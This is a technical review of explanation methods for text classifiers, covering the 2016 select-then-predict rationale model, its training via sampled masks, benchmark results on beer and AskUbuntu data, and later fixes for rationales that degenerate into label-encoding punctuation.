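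Testing whether explanations are stable took longer to reach text because words are discrete. Researchers can add invisible noise to an image and see whether the heatmap changes while the label stays the same, but with text they have to replace whole words with synonyms and check that the meaning survives. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, found that the problem had been widely studied for images but that there had been "limited progress" for text. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) found that most earlier work on the quality of explanations considered only images and could not be applied directly to text.

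Text also has no obvious neutral baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image for photographs and embeddings of zeros for text. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in the integrated gradients for one of its models and suggested that the zero baseline might be the cause. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argued for using BERT's mask token instead of the padding token that fills up short texts, because training has made the mask token equally suitable as a stand-in for any word.

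*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared mask tokens with padding as baselines. A good baseline should give an output near zero. For inputs of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with padding. For a single token it was 1.36 and 1.40, so even the mask token is not neutral in very short texts. Autoregressive models, which predict the next token and include most of today's large language models, have no mask token to use as a baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that their training never includes a token that stands for missing information.

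One solution is to replace words with plausible alternatives. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a widely used attribution library, recommends baselines that fit the context. Its example replaces "Dave" with "Sarah" and "lawyer" with "doctor". The text stays natural, but the score for "Dave" now measures the effect of writing "Dave" instead of "Sarah", not the effect of having a name at all.

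Images differ less from text here than they seem to. Stalder and colleagues found that their classifiers gave a completely black image relatively high scores for all classes. Black is therefore not a neutral baseline for the classifier, even though it is an easy one to agree on.

Context is another difficulty, because separate token scores hide the effect of "not" on "good". Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, proposed scoring whole sentences. They trained two copies of a classifier that differed only in their random starting weights and compared the explanations. The top-ranked sentences agreed more between the two copies than the top-ranked tokens did. A sentence score at least keeps "not" and "good" together, although it can't show that one reversed the other. Context is a weak explanation for the lag, because a single pixel means even less by itself than a single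 word. But neighbouring pixels in an image usually belong to the same object, so a rough patch of colour is often informative enough.

The important words in a text may also be far apart. Berman and colleagues complain that LIME, applied to their DNA classifier, produced scattered tokens that were hard to interpret even after they removed all scores below 0.5, though they show only one example. Scatter is not necessarily a fault. Transformers can combine tokens from opposite ends of a text, and if a classifier did so, a faithful explanation would be scattered too. The smoothness loss produces tidier passages partly because it penalises scattered selections. Berman and colleagues' explainer was much faster than LIME, however. At 26 seconds per sequence and level, LIME would have taken about three months on the test set, while their explainer needed under 16 hours of training and then 20 minutes.

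Some image tools also depended on convolutional networks, which keep a rough map of the image in their inner layers. The popular method Grad-CAM, for example, uses gradients to turn that map into a heatmap. Recurrent networks and transformers, which soon became the usual choice for text, mix information from distant tokens, so their inner layers provide no such map.

Adapting Grad-CAM to text was not a clear success, even on convolutional classifiers. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) tested whether explanations helped people recognise a poorly trained classifier. On Amazon reviews, the adapted Grad-CAM had the highest average score, but the difference from random highlighting was not significant. The other methods did no better, so the weak result was not specific to Grad-CAM. Gradients and occlusion work with any of these networks, so differences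 in architecture can explain only part of the lag.

The last cause is software. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the programs researchers use to evaluate explanations and found that most were general-purpose tools with methods from image or tabular applications. Quantus and OpenXAI, for example, lacked measures designed for text. The exception was ferret, which had five attribution methods and six measures. Dhaini and colleagues were presenting a competing program, so they had a reason to stress the gap, but their comparison lists specific missing features that anyone can check.

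### Where text was ahead

Work on text trailed work on images in heatmaps, stability tests and evaluation software, usually by a few years, but not in human rationales or in models that learn to select their evidence. Berman and colleagues therefore go too far when they open by claiming that no easily understood explanation methods exist for discrete tokens.

Zaidan and colleagues were collecting highlighted passages in 2007, six years before the first saliency maps from deep image classifiers. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) called such annotations "relatively easy to obtain" for text. For images, they found only one relevant dataset, with 536 hand-drawn boxes. e-SNLI, one of the text datasets in EvalxNLP, has 549,367 examples. Image researchers also have outlines of objects, which Stalder and colleagues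 used to score their masks. But an outline marks the whole object, and a classifier may need only part of it, such as a dog's face.

Learned selection also appeared early for text. In the generator-encoder model of 2016, a decade before Berman and colleagues' paper, one network chose words and another classified the text from them. Learned masks for an existing text classifier appeared in 2020, two years before Stalder and colleagues' image explainer, though other researchers had trained a mask network for images in 2017.

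Image and text researchers also preferred different kinds of explanation, so text looks further behind when progress is judged by heatmaps. The 2022 review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* found that most heatmap explanations were for images, while research on text inputs mostly produced explanations in words.

By 2026 the lag has reversed in one important area, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report in *Prisma* that vision "has lagged behind" language here, partly for lack of tools and ready-trained components. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) adds that the features inside vision models are often hard to describe in words and that an image has many more patches to trace than a typical test sentence has tokens. Joseph and colleagues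 also note that image patches have no standard dictionary, whereas every token comes from a list that people can read, so the discreteness of text can be an advantage in this area.

Attribution software has changed too. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) built *Interpreto*, a library with ten attribution methods, for language models first and plan to add vision transformers later.

Applied work is less advanced. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers, and 73% reported low satisfaction with the explanation methods they used for text. The study had no comparison group working with images, so it can't show that satisfaction is lower for text. In healthcare, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 35 studies that tested explanations on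 users with tabular data, 27 with images and only 4 with text. Part of the gap between images and text may exist because many medical AI systems work with scans.

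## A classifier that must choose its evidence first: the 2016 generator-encoder model

Berman and colleagues trained their explainer for a classifier that was already finished, and much of the accuracy disappeared when they rounded the masks to 0 and 1. An older design trains a selector and a classifier together and uses hard masks from the start, so the classifier learns to work from selections. Most later research on extracted rationales builds on the version in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). Lei explains the motive in MIT News' *Making computers explain themselves*, saying that doctors distrust machine learning largely because it gives them no evidence for its predictions.

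### Two requirements and no marked examples

Lei and colleagues define a rationale as a subset of the input words that meets two requirements. It must be short and coherent, with its few words forming phrases. It must also be sufficient, so that the selected words alone lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. The researchers assume that people can interpret a short selection, but do not test this on readers.

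The model learns only from texts and their ratings, without the human rationales that Zaidan and colleagues' method uses in training. Byron Wallace, a computer scientist who had a similar paper at the same conference, told MIT News that the MIT approach was probably better than his own, which assumed that people would mark a sentence as the reason for each label.

### The generator and the predictor

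For a text x of l words, the generator produces a probability distribution p(z|x) over masks z = (z₁, …, z_l). In the independent version, each word has its own probability, and the software draws each z_t separately:

p(z|x) = p(z₁|x) × p(z₂|x) × … × p(z_l|x)

The probabilities come from two recurrent networks, one running forwards through the text and one backwards, so each word's probability depends on the words on both sides but not on whether the previous word was selected. Suppose a review praises a beer's colour in two places and either phrase would be enough. If each phrase has a 50% chance of being selected, the independent generator has a 50% chance of selecting both or neither.

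The recurrent version makes each probability depend on the selections so far:

p(z|x) = p(z₁|x) × p(z₂|x, z₁) × … × p(z_l|x, z₁, …, z_{l−1})

An additional hidden state, updated at each word, records the earlier selections, so the generator can give the second phrase a low probability after sampling the first.

The predictor, which Lei and colleagues call the encoder, is another recurrent network. It processes the selected words in order and converts its final state into one or more numbers between 0 and 1. For the beer reviews, these numbers are star ratings scaled to that range, so strictly speaking the model predicts ratings, not classes.

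### The cost of a selection

The two parts have a common cost function:

cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first term is the squared error between the prediction from the rationale, enc(z, x), and the correct rating y. The second adds λ₁ for every selected word. The third adds λ₂ whenever the mask switches between 0 and 1, much like Berman and colleagues' smoothness loss.

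For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ to twice λ₁. With λ₁ at 0.0003, selecting an unbroken 20-word passage from the middle of a review adds 0.0072 to the loss, while selecting 20 isolated words adds 0.03. Their best network on full reviews had a squared error of 0.0087, so penalties of this size can affect which words the model selects.

The first term compares the prediction with the reviewer's rating, although the second requirement refers to the prediction from the full text. Training therefore favours words that are sufficient for the right answer, and the rationale doesn't explain the decision of a separate full-text classifier. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call the approach "data-centric" because it looks for the connection between texts and labels, not for the reasons behind a particular model's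 output. Later versions for classification replace the squared error with cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities. The aim is then to choose the rationale that gives the most information about the label, which is called the maximum mutual information criterion.

### Learning from sampled selections

Because the generator draws its masks at random, training minimises the expected cost, an average over all possible masks:

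E[cost] = Σ_z p(z|x) × cost(z, x, y)

The sum has 2ˡ terms, one for each possible mask. The average beer review has 145 words, so it has more than 10⁴³ possible masks, far too many to go through.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) point out in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* that gradients do not flow through discrete samples, so drawing one mask and backpropagating as usual fails. Berman and colleagues avoided this problem with soft masks, but Lei and colleagues kept hard masks and used a method in the style of REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

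Let θ be the generator's weights. Once a mask is fixed, its cost no longer depends on θ, so only the probabilities change:

∂E[cost]/∂θ = Σ_z cost(z, x, y) × ∂p(z|x)/∂θ

The derivative of a logarithm is ∂log p/∂θ = (∂p/∂θ)/p, so p × ∂log p/∂θ can replace ∂p/∂θ:

∂E[cost]/∂θ = Σ_z p(z|x) × cost(z, x, y) × ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ = E[cost(z, x, y) × ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ]

This is again an average over masks, weighted by how often the generator draws each one. The software can estimate it by drawing a few masks, multiplying each mask's cost by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. The estimate uses only the value of the cost, so the software never has to differentiate through the mask.

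The predictor is easier to train than the generator because its weights don't affect which masks the generator draws. Its gradient can be estimated by computing the ordinary gradient of the loss for each drawn rationale and averaging the results.

### One training step on a five-word review

Take the invented review "Lovely amber colour, stale taste", with an appearance rating of 4.5 stars, or 0.9. Suppose training has just begun and the independent generator gives every word a probability of 0.5. To keep the numbers readable, let λ₁ be 0.01 and λ₂ be 0.02.

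The software draws two masks. The first selects "lovely amber", and the predictor gives 0.8. The squared error is 0.01, the two selected words add 0.02 and the single switch in the mask adds 0.02, for a total of 0.05. The second mask selects "amber" and "stale", and the predictor gives 0.4. The squared error is 0.25, the two words add 0.02 and the four switches add 0.08, for a total of 0.35.

Each word's probability is the sigmoid of a score, and the gradient of log p(z|x) with respect to that score is z_t minus the probability. Here that is +0.5 for a selected word and −0.5 for any other. Multiplying by the costs, averaging over the two masks and moving each score against its gradient, with a step size of 1, gives:

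| | lovely | amber | colour | stale | taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mask (cost 0.05) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second mask (cost 0.35) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average gradient | −0.075 | 0.100 | −0.100 | 0.075 | −0.100 |
| New probability | 0.519 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.481 | 0.525 |
| New probability, with 0.2 subtracted from each cost | 0.519 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.500 |

"Lovely" becomes more likely and "stale" less likely, as they should. But "taste" also becomes more likely, although it has nothing to do with appearance, and "amber" becomes less likely. This happens only because every mask has a positive cost, and "amber" happened to be in both masks and "taste" in neither.

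The estimate is correct on average over many draws, but it has high variance, so any single draw can be far off. This is because one number, the total cost, is the only feedback for every word, and an average beer review has 145 words instead of five.

One standard remedy is to subtract a reference value from each cost, such as a running average of earlier costs. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all masks always add up to 1. With a reference value of 0.2, only "lovely" and "stale" move in the example. Lei and colleagues say they could add such variance reduction, and Lei (2017) lists it under future work in *Interpretable Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*. Later researchers also developed masks that allow ordinary gradients.

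The predictor learns from the same two draws. It should have given 0.9 both times, but the gradient at its output is five times larger for "amber" and "stale" than for "lovely amber", so it learns mainly to associate a poor selection with a high rating. Other reviews should correct this, since "stale" will also appear in reviews of ugly beers, but the example shows that each part has to learn from the other's mistaken outputs.

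### The beer reviews

In *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) assembled 1,586,259 reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's look, smell, taste and feel as well as giving an overall score. They wanted to identify which aspect each sentence discusses, and needed a correctly labelled test set. They first tried crowdworkers, whose labels matched the researchers' own only about 30% of the time, hardly better than chance. They then recruited two people who could answer questions about beer, and both labelled the same 1,000 reviews (9,245 sentences). The two agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and its maximum is 1).

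Lei and colleagues used 994 of the labelled reviews as their test set. A beer that scores well on one aspect tends to score well on the others, and the average correlation between two ratings was 63.5%. This was a problem because a model could predict the appearance rating partly from praise for the taste.

To reduce the correlation between aspect ratings, they fitted a simple linear model that predicted each aspect's rating from the other four. They then selected the reviews with the largest prediction errors, stopping when the correlation between ratings in the selected set rose sharply. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each of three aspects: appearance, smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). They left out taste because its correlation with the overall score was still more than 50%.

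In the full dataset, "delicious" is evidence for a high appearance rating, and a rationale that contained it could be sufficient. After filtering, most of the useful evidence is in the sentences about the aspect being predicted. The experiment therefore tests whether the model finds those sentences when there is little other evidence, which is easier than finding them in unfiltered reviews.

### How many selected words were on the right topic

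The main measure was precision, the share of selected words that lie in sentences about the target aspect. Lei and colleagues compared their two generators with an attention model and a linear model. The attention model gives each word a weight and predicts from a weighted average of the network's internal states, and its highest-weighted words are the rationale. The linear model uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and the highest-weighted ones are its rationale. All four models selected about 13% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

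| Model | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Independent generator | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Recurrent generator | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The recurrent generator did best on all three aspects, but its lead over the independent generator was at most 1.5 percentage points. On the smell aspect, both selected poor rationales in the first rounds of training and then improved quickly. The recurrent generator learned faster, but their final results were similar.

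The result seems to be reproducible. Bastings and colleagues measured 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% with their own version of the model. But performance can vary with the random starting weights. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a more recent version five times per aspect and let it select about 15% of the words. Precision averaged 75.0% for appearance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 67.0% for smell, with a standard deviation of 12.1. These averages aren't directly comparable with the 2016 figures, because the networks were different and the longer selections for smell make high precision harder, but the spread for smell suggests that the result of a single run may be unreliable.

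The linear model was better than the table suggests. In Lei's thesis, its precision for appearance was 73.9% when it selected only 1% of the words, and fell to 38.3% at 13%. Its strongest words were usually in the right sentences, but the comparison required it to add weaker ones. It also hadn't been trained to make selections of a given length, whereas the generators were penalised during training for every extra word. Random selection would have a precision of only about 18%, because human rationales for appearance cover about 18% of the text, according to *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019).

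Precision in this test measures plausibility, not faithfulness. It is a weak measure even of plausibility, because McAuley and colleagues' annotators marked the topic of each sentence rather than the reason for the rating. If a sentence begins "poured into a pint glass", every one of those words counts as correct for appearance, though none indicates whether the beer looked good. MIT News therefore overstated the result when it reported that a match with the annotations meant the system had found the same basis for judgement as the human annotator.

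### Were the selections sufficient?

Sufficiency needs a separate test, for which Lei and colleagues used models that predicted all the ratings at once. They report that when the model extracted only a few words, its error was close to that of their best full-text network (0.0087, or a typical error of just under half a star). The precision figures come from other models, each trained on a single aspect, so the two results do not show that the same selections were both on topic and sufficient.

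Later tests showed more clearly that performance drops when only the selected words are used. In Bastings and colleagues' comparison, the full text still gave the lowest error. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* turned the ratings into a classification task and limited the 2016 model to 10% of the words, which gave an accuracy of 82.05%, compared with 87.59% for the whole review.

### Finding similar questions on AskUbuntu

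The task in the second experiment was to find earlier questions similar to a new one on AskUbuntu, a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. The dataset had 167,000 questions, each with a title and a longer body, and 16,000 pairs that users had marked as similar. The predictor turned each question into a vector, and training pushed the vectors of similar questions closer together than those of random pairs. For each test question, the model ranked 20 candidates. The score was mean average precision, which is high when the similar questions are near the top of the list.

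Here a good rationale is one that works as a replacement for the question, so the test measures usefulness for the task and needs no human highlights:

| Text used | Share of words | Score on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Title only | 10.1% | 60.0% |
| Body only | 89.9% | 53.0% |
| Independent generator | 9.7% | 53.6% |
| Independent generator | 19.7% | 52.6% |
| Recurrent generator | 11.6% | 54.6% |
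| Recurrent generator | 32.8% | 55.6% |

The best selection scored 2.6 points higher than the whole question body while using about a third of the words. Long questions often contain irrelevant detail, so leaving text out can help. Some rationales included error messages, which rarely appear in titles but are a good way to recognise the same problem.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Lei's thesis reports test scores for 41 runs with different settings, and only 11 scored above 53.0%. The comparison also seems to favour the rationales, because the generator could select words from the title, which the body-only model did not have. Lei and colleagues describe the rationales as getting close to the titles, but the 56.5% score they cite comes from the development set, which they used to choose the settings. On the test set, the best rationales scored 4.4 points below the titles.

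### What the predictor never receives

In any select-then-predict model, words outside the rationale cannot directly affect the prediction. This is the main advantage of such models, and it does not depend on these scores. Liu, Niu and colleagues call it "certification of exclusion". The attention model has no similar property, because every word with a weight above zero still affects its output.

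The rationale gives much less information about the words that remain. Lei and colleagues' opening example is a review with five stars for look, with the rationale "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The same sentence also complains about limited carbonation. The mask excludes the complaint from the prediction, but it does not show whether the generator treated it as unimportant, as evidence against five stars, or as not worth the penalty for selecting a few more words. Estimating which selected words raised the predicted rating would require applying an attribution method to the predictor.

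People can understand the reasoning behind a prediction by reading its rationale only if the predictor uses the words roughly as a person would. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023), a survey that uses the 2016 model as its example of extracted rationales, suggests that reading the rationale is enough. But the model's cost function doesn't require the predictor to use words as people do. Its value is low whenever the selection is short, unbroken and good for predicting the rating, whatever the words mean. In a hand-picked example from *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, a model of this type correctly predicted a positive appearance rating from a rationale that consisted of a single full stop.

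## When the two parts agree on the wrong words

Training rewards a model for predicting the right label from a short, unbroken rationale. A model can satisfy this by selecting a single full stop as its rationale and correctly labelling a beer's appearance "positive". *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* calls this failure degeneration, in which the rationale encodes the label in something trivial, such as punctuation or position, and leaves out the words that explain it. Training the generator and the predictor together causes the failure, and researchers have proposed fixes for it since 2019.

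### A full stop that means "positive"

Four invented reviews are enough to show the problem:

| Review | Label | Rationale | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovely amber, thick head. | positive | . | positive |
| Clear gold, good lacing. | positive | . | positive |
| Murky brown, no head. | negative | , | negative |
| Pale yellow, hardly any foam. | negative | , | negative |

The generator receives the whole review, so it can determine the label by itself. It selects the full stop from positive reviews and the comma from negative ones, and the predictor learns which label each mark stands for, reaching 100% accuracy. As the design guarantees, the predictor receives none of the other words, but the generator has already used "lovely" and "murky" to determine the label.

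The maximum mutual information criterion cannot distinguish this from a good rationale. It favours the rationale Z with the highest value of

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. With two equally common labels, H(Y) is 1 bit. Every review contains a full stop, so its presence gives 0 bits of information about the label. Its selection gives the full 1 bit, and no phrase about the beer can do better. Position works equally well as a code. In an example from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the rationale is always the first word of the text for one label and the last word for the other.

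Such a code can start by accident. Suppose that early in training, the generator selects the full stop in 30 of 50 positive reviews and 20 of 50 negative ones, and the comma in the rest. The predictor minimizes its loss by giving "positive" a probability of 60% after a full stop and 40% after a comma. For a positive review, selecting the full stop then gives a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51, and selecting the comma gives −ln 0.4 = 0.92. The next update makes the generator select the full stop in more positive reviews, which makes the predictor more confident about full stops, and the two changes keep reinforcing each other. A predictor that has received only punctuation can't yet use "thick head", so selecting it would do little to reduce the loss.

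Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, list agreement on the wrong words among six common faults of jointly trained models. They call it interlocking because each part can adapt too quickly to the other's early noise.

The 2016 beer experiments may have avoided the worst of this problem because they predicted ratings, which give finer feedback than two classes. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* rebuilt the 2016 model and let it select 10% of the words. The model's precision was 90.1% with ratings and 86.1% with two classes.

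### Masks without sampling noise

One group of repairs makes the generator easier to train. The 2016 model learns from randomly drawn masks, which makes its training noisy. Bastings and colleagues replaced these draws with HardKuma, a random variable that can be exactly 0 or exactly 1 but still has usable gradients. The generator outputs two numbers, a and b, for each word. The software draws u at random between 0 and 1 and calculates

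k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

z = min(1, max(0, t))

The first line gives a number between 0 and 1, the second stretches the range slightly beyond both ends, and the third sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. If a and b are both 0.5, then u = 0.1 gives z = 0, u = 0.5 gives z = 0.575 and u = 0.9 gives z = 1. All the randomness is in u, which doesn't depend on the generator's weights, so ordinary gradients can pass through z to a and b. The chance that z is 0 also has an exact formula, so the generator can be trained to select a chosen share of the words.

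Precision on the beer reviews was 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. The palate figure was 9.3 points above that of Bastings and colleagues' own version of the 2016 model. However, when a mask value between 0 and 1 is the most likely outcome for a word, the finished model uses such a value, so the word reaches the predictor at reduced strength.

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, removed the randomness altogether. Their generator gives each word a score sᵢ, and the mask is the solution to an optimisation problem. In simplified form, it maximises

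Σ sᵢzᵢ + r Σ zᵢzᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ zᵢ²

where each zᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and their sum may not exceed a budget. The first term favours high-scoring words and the second favours neighbours. The third makes the solution suitable for training with gradients. These masks can also contain fractions, though many entries are exactly 0.

Guerreiro and Martins trained every model with five random seeds. On hotel reviews, the 2016 sampling method averaged a classification score of 66 out of 100. Subtracting a running average from the losses, the standard way to reduce gradient noise, lowered the score to 56. SPECTRA scored 91, and its five runs ranged only from 90 to 92.

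Agreement with human rationales was measured with the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of the human rationale that the model selects). On the beer reviews, HardKuma's F1 ranged from 0 to 90 depending on the seed, because some runs selected no words, while SPECTRA's ranged from 56 to 68. On the hotel reviews, HardKuma agreed better with the annotators, with an average F1 of 52 compared with SPECTRA's 37.

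These methods make training steadier, but they keep its goal. The full-stop code remains a perfect solution with either kind of mask.

### A third network for the leftover words

When the rationale is a full stop, all the real evidence is in the text that the generator left out. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore adds a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the leftover words. The generator's loss gains the term

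max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

where L_p is the predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's loss and h is a margin. The term is zero only if the leftover words predict the label worse than the rationale does, by at least h. With the full-stop code, both losses are close to zero and the generator pays a penalty of about h. It can avoid the penalty only by moving the informative words into the rationale.

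The paper proves that the combined loss is lowest when the selection is short, is sufficient, and leaves little evidence in the rest of the text. The proof assumes predictors of unlimited power and doesn't show that training will find such a selection.

The researchers also designed an "introspective" generator to improve accuracy. A separate classifier first predicts the label from the full review, and the generator receives that label as an extra input. The drawback is that this makes label codes easier to produce. The results for beer appearance, with 10% of the words selected, were:

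| Model | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| 2016 design with third network | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Introspective | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Introspective with third network | 86.2% | 85.7% |

The introspective generator almost matched a full-text classifier's 87.6% accuracy, but it selected much worse words. Adding the third network restored nearly all of the lost precision. The third network helped the 2016 design little at this length, but it raised recall from 80.0% to 85.2% when the design selected 20% of the words.

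A harder test used only the sentences about appearance, so finding the right topic was no longer enough. A classifier that received only the leftover words was right for 74.6% of reviews with the 2016 design and 85.8% with the introspective generator. Adding the third network to the introspective generator lowered this to 73.6%, still far above chance. The third network therefore discourages codes, but its rationales, which averaged eight words, still omit much of the evidence. People who saw only the leftover words guessed the label correctly 58.0% of the time with the third network and 63.5% with the 2016 design.

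### Separate evidence for each label

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) instead proposes a model that selects evidence for both labels from every review, whatever its true label. A network called the discriminator then estimates whether each selection came from a review that really has the label it was selected to support.

For the label "positive", the training rewards selections from positive reviews that the discriminator recognises, and selections from negative reviews that it mistakes for the real thing. This makes a full stop useless as a code, because the generator can select one from a negative review just as easily. "Thick head" is harder to imitate. If the generator selects word i in a share pᵢ of positive reviews, and the word occurs in a share Qᵢ of negative ones, the best imitation selects it in a share

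min(pᵢ, Qᵢ)

of negative reviews. For a full stop, the imitation is exact. For a word with p = 40% and Q = 5%, a gap of 35 points remains, and the discriminator can use it.

The proof assumes a review is a collection of independent words, so it ignores context. The generator for "positive" could select "good" from "not good". Chang and colleagues warned the people judging their selections that some were designed to mislead them, for example by hiding negations.

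They also compared the model with a post-hoc explainer. This used a finished classifier, trained on full reviews, and trained one generator per label to find the words that raised that label's score most. Chang and colleagues describe it as closely related to gradient-based explanation. The F1 scores for evidence supporting the true label were:

| Reviews | 2016 design | Post-hoc explainer | Class-wise model |
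|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 29.5 | 39.8 | 43.6 |
| Amazon electronics | 31.3 | 38.8 | 46.4 |
| Beer appearance | 56.2 | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| Beer aroma | 57.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| Beer palate | 47.5 | 29.4 | 50.9 |

The class-wise model beat the explainer throughout, but only narrowly on aroma, where both did much worse than the 2016 design. Chang and colleagues suggest that the human rationales for aroma often mix praise and criticism, which a model that separates the two cannot match.

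The explainer had a higher F1 than the class-wise model for evidence against the true label, with 47.4 versus 31.5 on books and 30.7 versus 23.1 on electronics. It also selected more text, and its selections were slightly less precise. These scores don't show which explanations are more faithful, because they measure agreement with annotators. The explainer was also applied to a different classifier, which may have relied on words that no annotator would mark.

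### A correlation that the generator creates

Researchers often blame such codes on correlations in the data, like the one between a beer's look and its smell. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues argue that the generator can create a misleading correlation in a dataset that has none.

Their argument is about sampling. Training treats the pairs of rationales and labels as if they showed how labels depend on rationales in general, P(Y|Z). In fact, the pairs show P(Y|Z, g), which also depends on the generator g that made the selections. A trivial pattern t can be unrelated to the label in the data and still predict it among the selections:

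P(Y = 1 | t) = 0.5, but P(Y = 1 | Z = t, g) > 0.5

The accidental full stops in the earlier example fit this pattern. Half of the reviews that contain a full stop are positive, but among the reviews from which the generator selected a full stop, 60% are positive.

Liu and colleagues trained a generator on reviews of beer aroma without rewarding it for accuracy, so it selected a roughly random 10% of the text. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections, so they seemed to contain little real sentiment. Liu and colleagues conclude that the predictor had learned to use meaningless patterns.

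This experiment is weaker than it looks. Training did not reward the generator for treating positive and negative reviews differently, and the predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may just have memorised fragments. The 58% may also be too low, because the second classifier had never been trained on fragments. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a classifier trained on random selections of 10% of the text was right for 65.7% of reviews, though it was predicting ratings for appearance, not aroma.

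The attack is a more direct test. Liu and colleagues add another network, the attacker, which selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as "positive", the attacker only needs to select a full stop from a negative review. If the predictor relies on "thick head", the attacker will find nothing suitable in most negative reviews. Attacks on the standard model succeeded very often. Some of these successes may have a harmless explanation, since a review that criticises a beer's appearance may praise its taste, and the attacker can select the praise.

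The remedy uses the attacker during training. The predictor still learns to classify the generator's selections, but it also learns to give both labels a probability of 50% on the attacker's selections. With this training, the attack success rate fell to around 50%.

One worry is that this could also suppress genuine evidence. Suppose a positive phrase occurs in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative ones. If the generator selects it wherever it can from the positive reviews and the attacker does so from the negative ones, the predictor's probability for "positive" settles at

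1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

With shares of 80% and 20%, the formula gives 0.9. The value never falls below 0.75 if the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so genuine evidence survives. But the formula also gives 0.75 for a full stop that occurs in every review. The remedy therefore raises the loss for using the code but doesn't rule it out. Each selected full stop adds a loss of −ln 0.75 = 0.29, compared with 0.11 for the phrase.

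With about 10% of the words selected, the results were:

| Reviews | F1, standard | F1, with attacker | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Beer aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 82.9% | 86.3% |
| Beer palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| Hotel location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
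| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 96.0% | 96.5% |

For hotel service, agreement with the annotators rose by 13.6 points while accuracy fell by half a point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to suspect the standard model's rationales. However, all these results come from a single random seed.

### When part of a rationale is enough

*Breaking Free from MMI*, by Liu and colleagues (a team that overlaps with the first), makes a different objection to the maximum mutual information criterion. It argues that even when the generator selects real evidence, the criterion gives it little extra reward for finding all of that evidence.

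Their example is a restaurant review: "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Suppose that each half adds 3 to the predictor's score for "positive". With neither half, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. One half raises the probability to 0.953 and cuts the loss to 0.05, and the second half cuts it only to 0.002. The two halves are equally good evidence, but whichever comes second reduces the loss by about a fourteenth as much as the first. In terms of mutual information, for two overlapping parts R₁ and R₂,

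I(Y; R₂ | R₁) ≤ I(Y; R₂)

This doesn't hold for every pair of words. "Not" can tell more about the label once "good" is known.

Whether this is a fault depends on what a rationale is for. Lei and colleagues asked for a short selection that was sufficient, and selecting half of the sentence meets that standard. It fails only if the rationale should contain all the evidence or match annotators who marked both halves.

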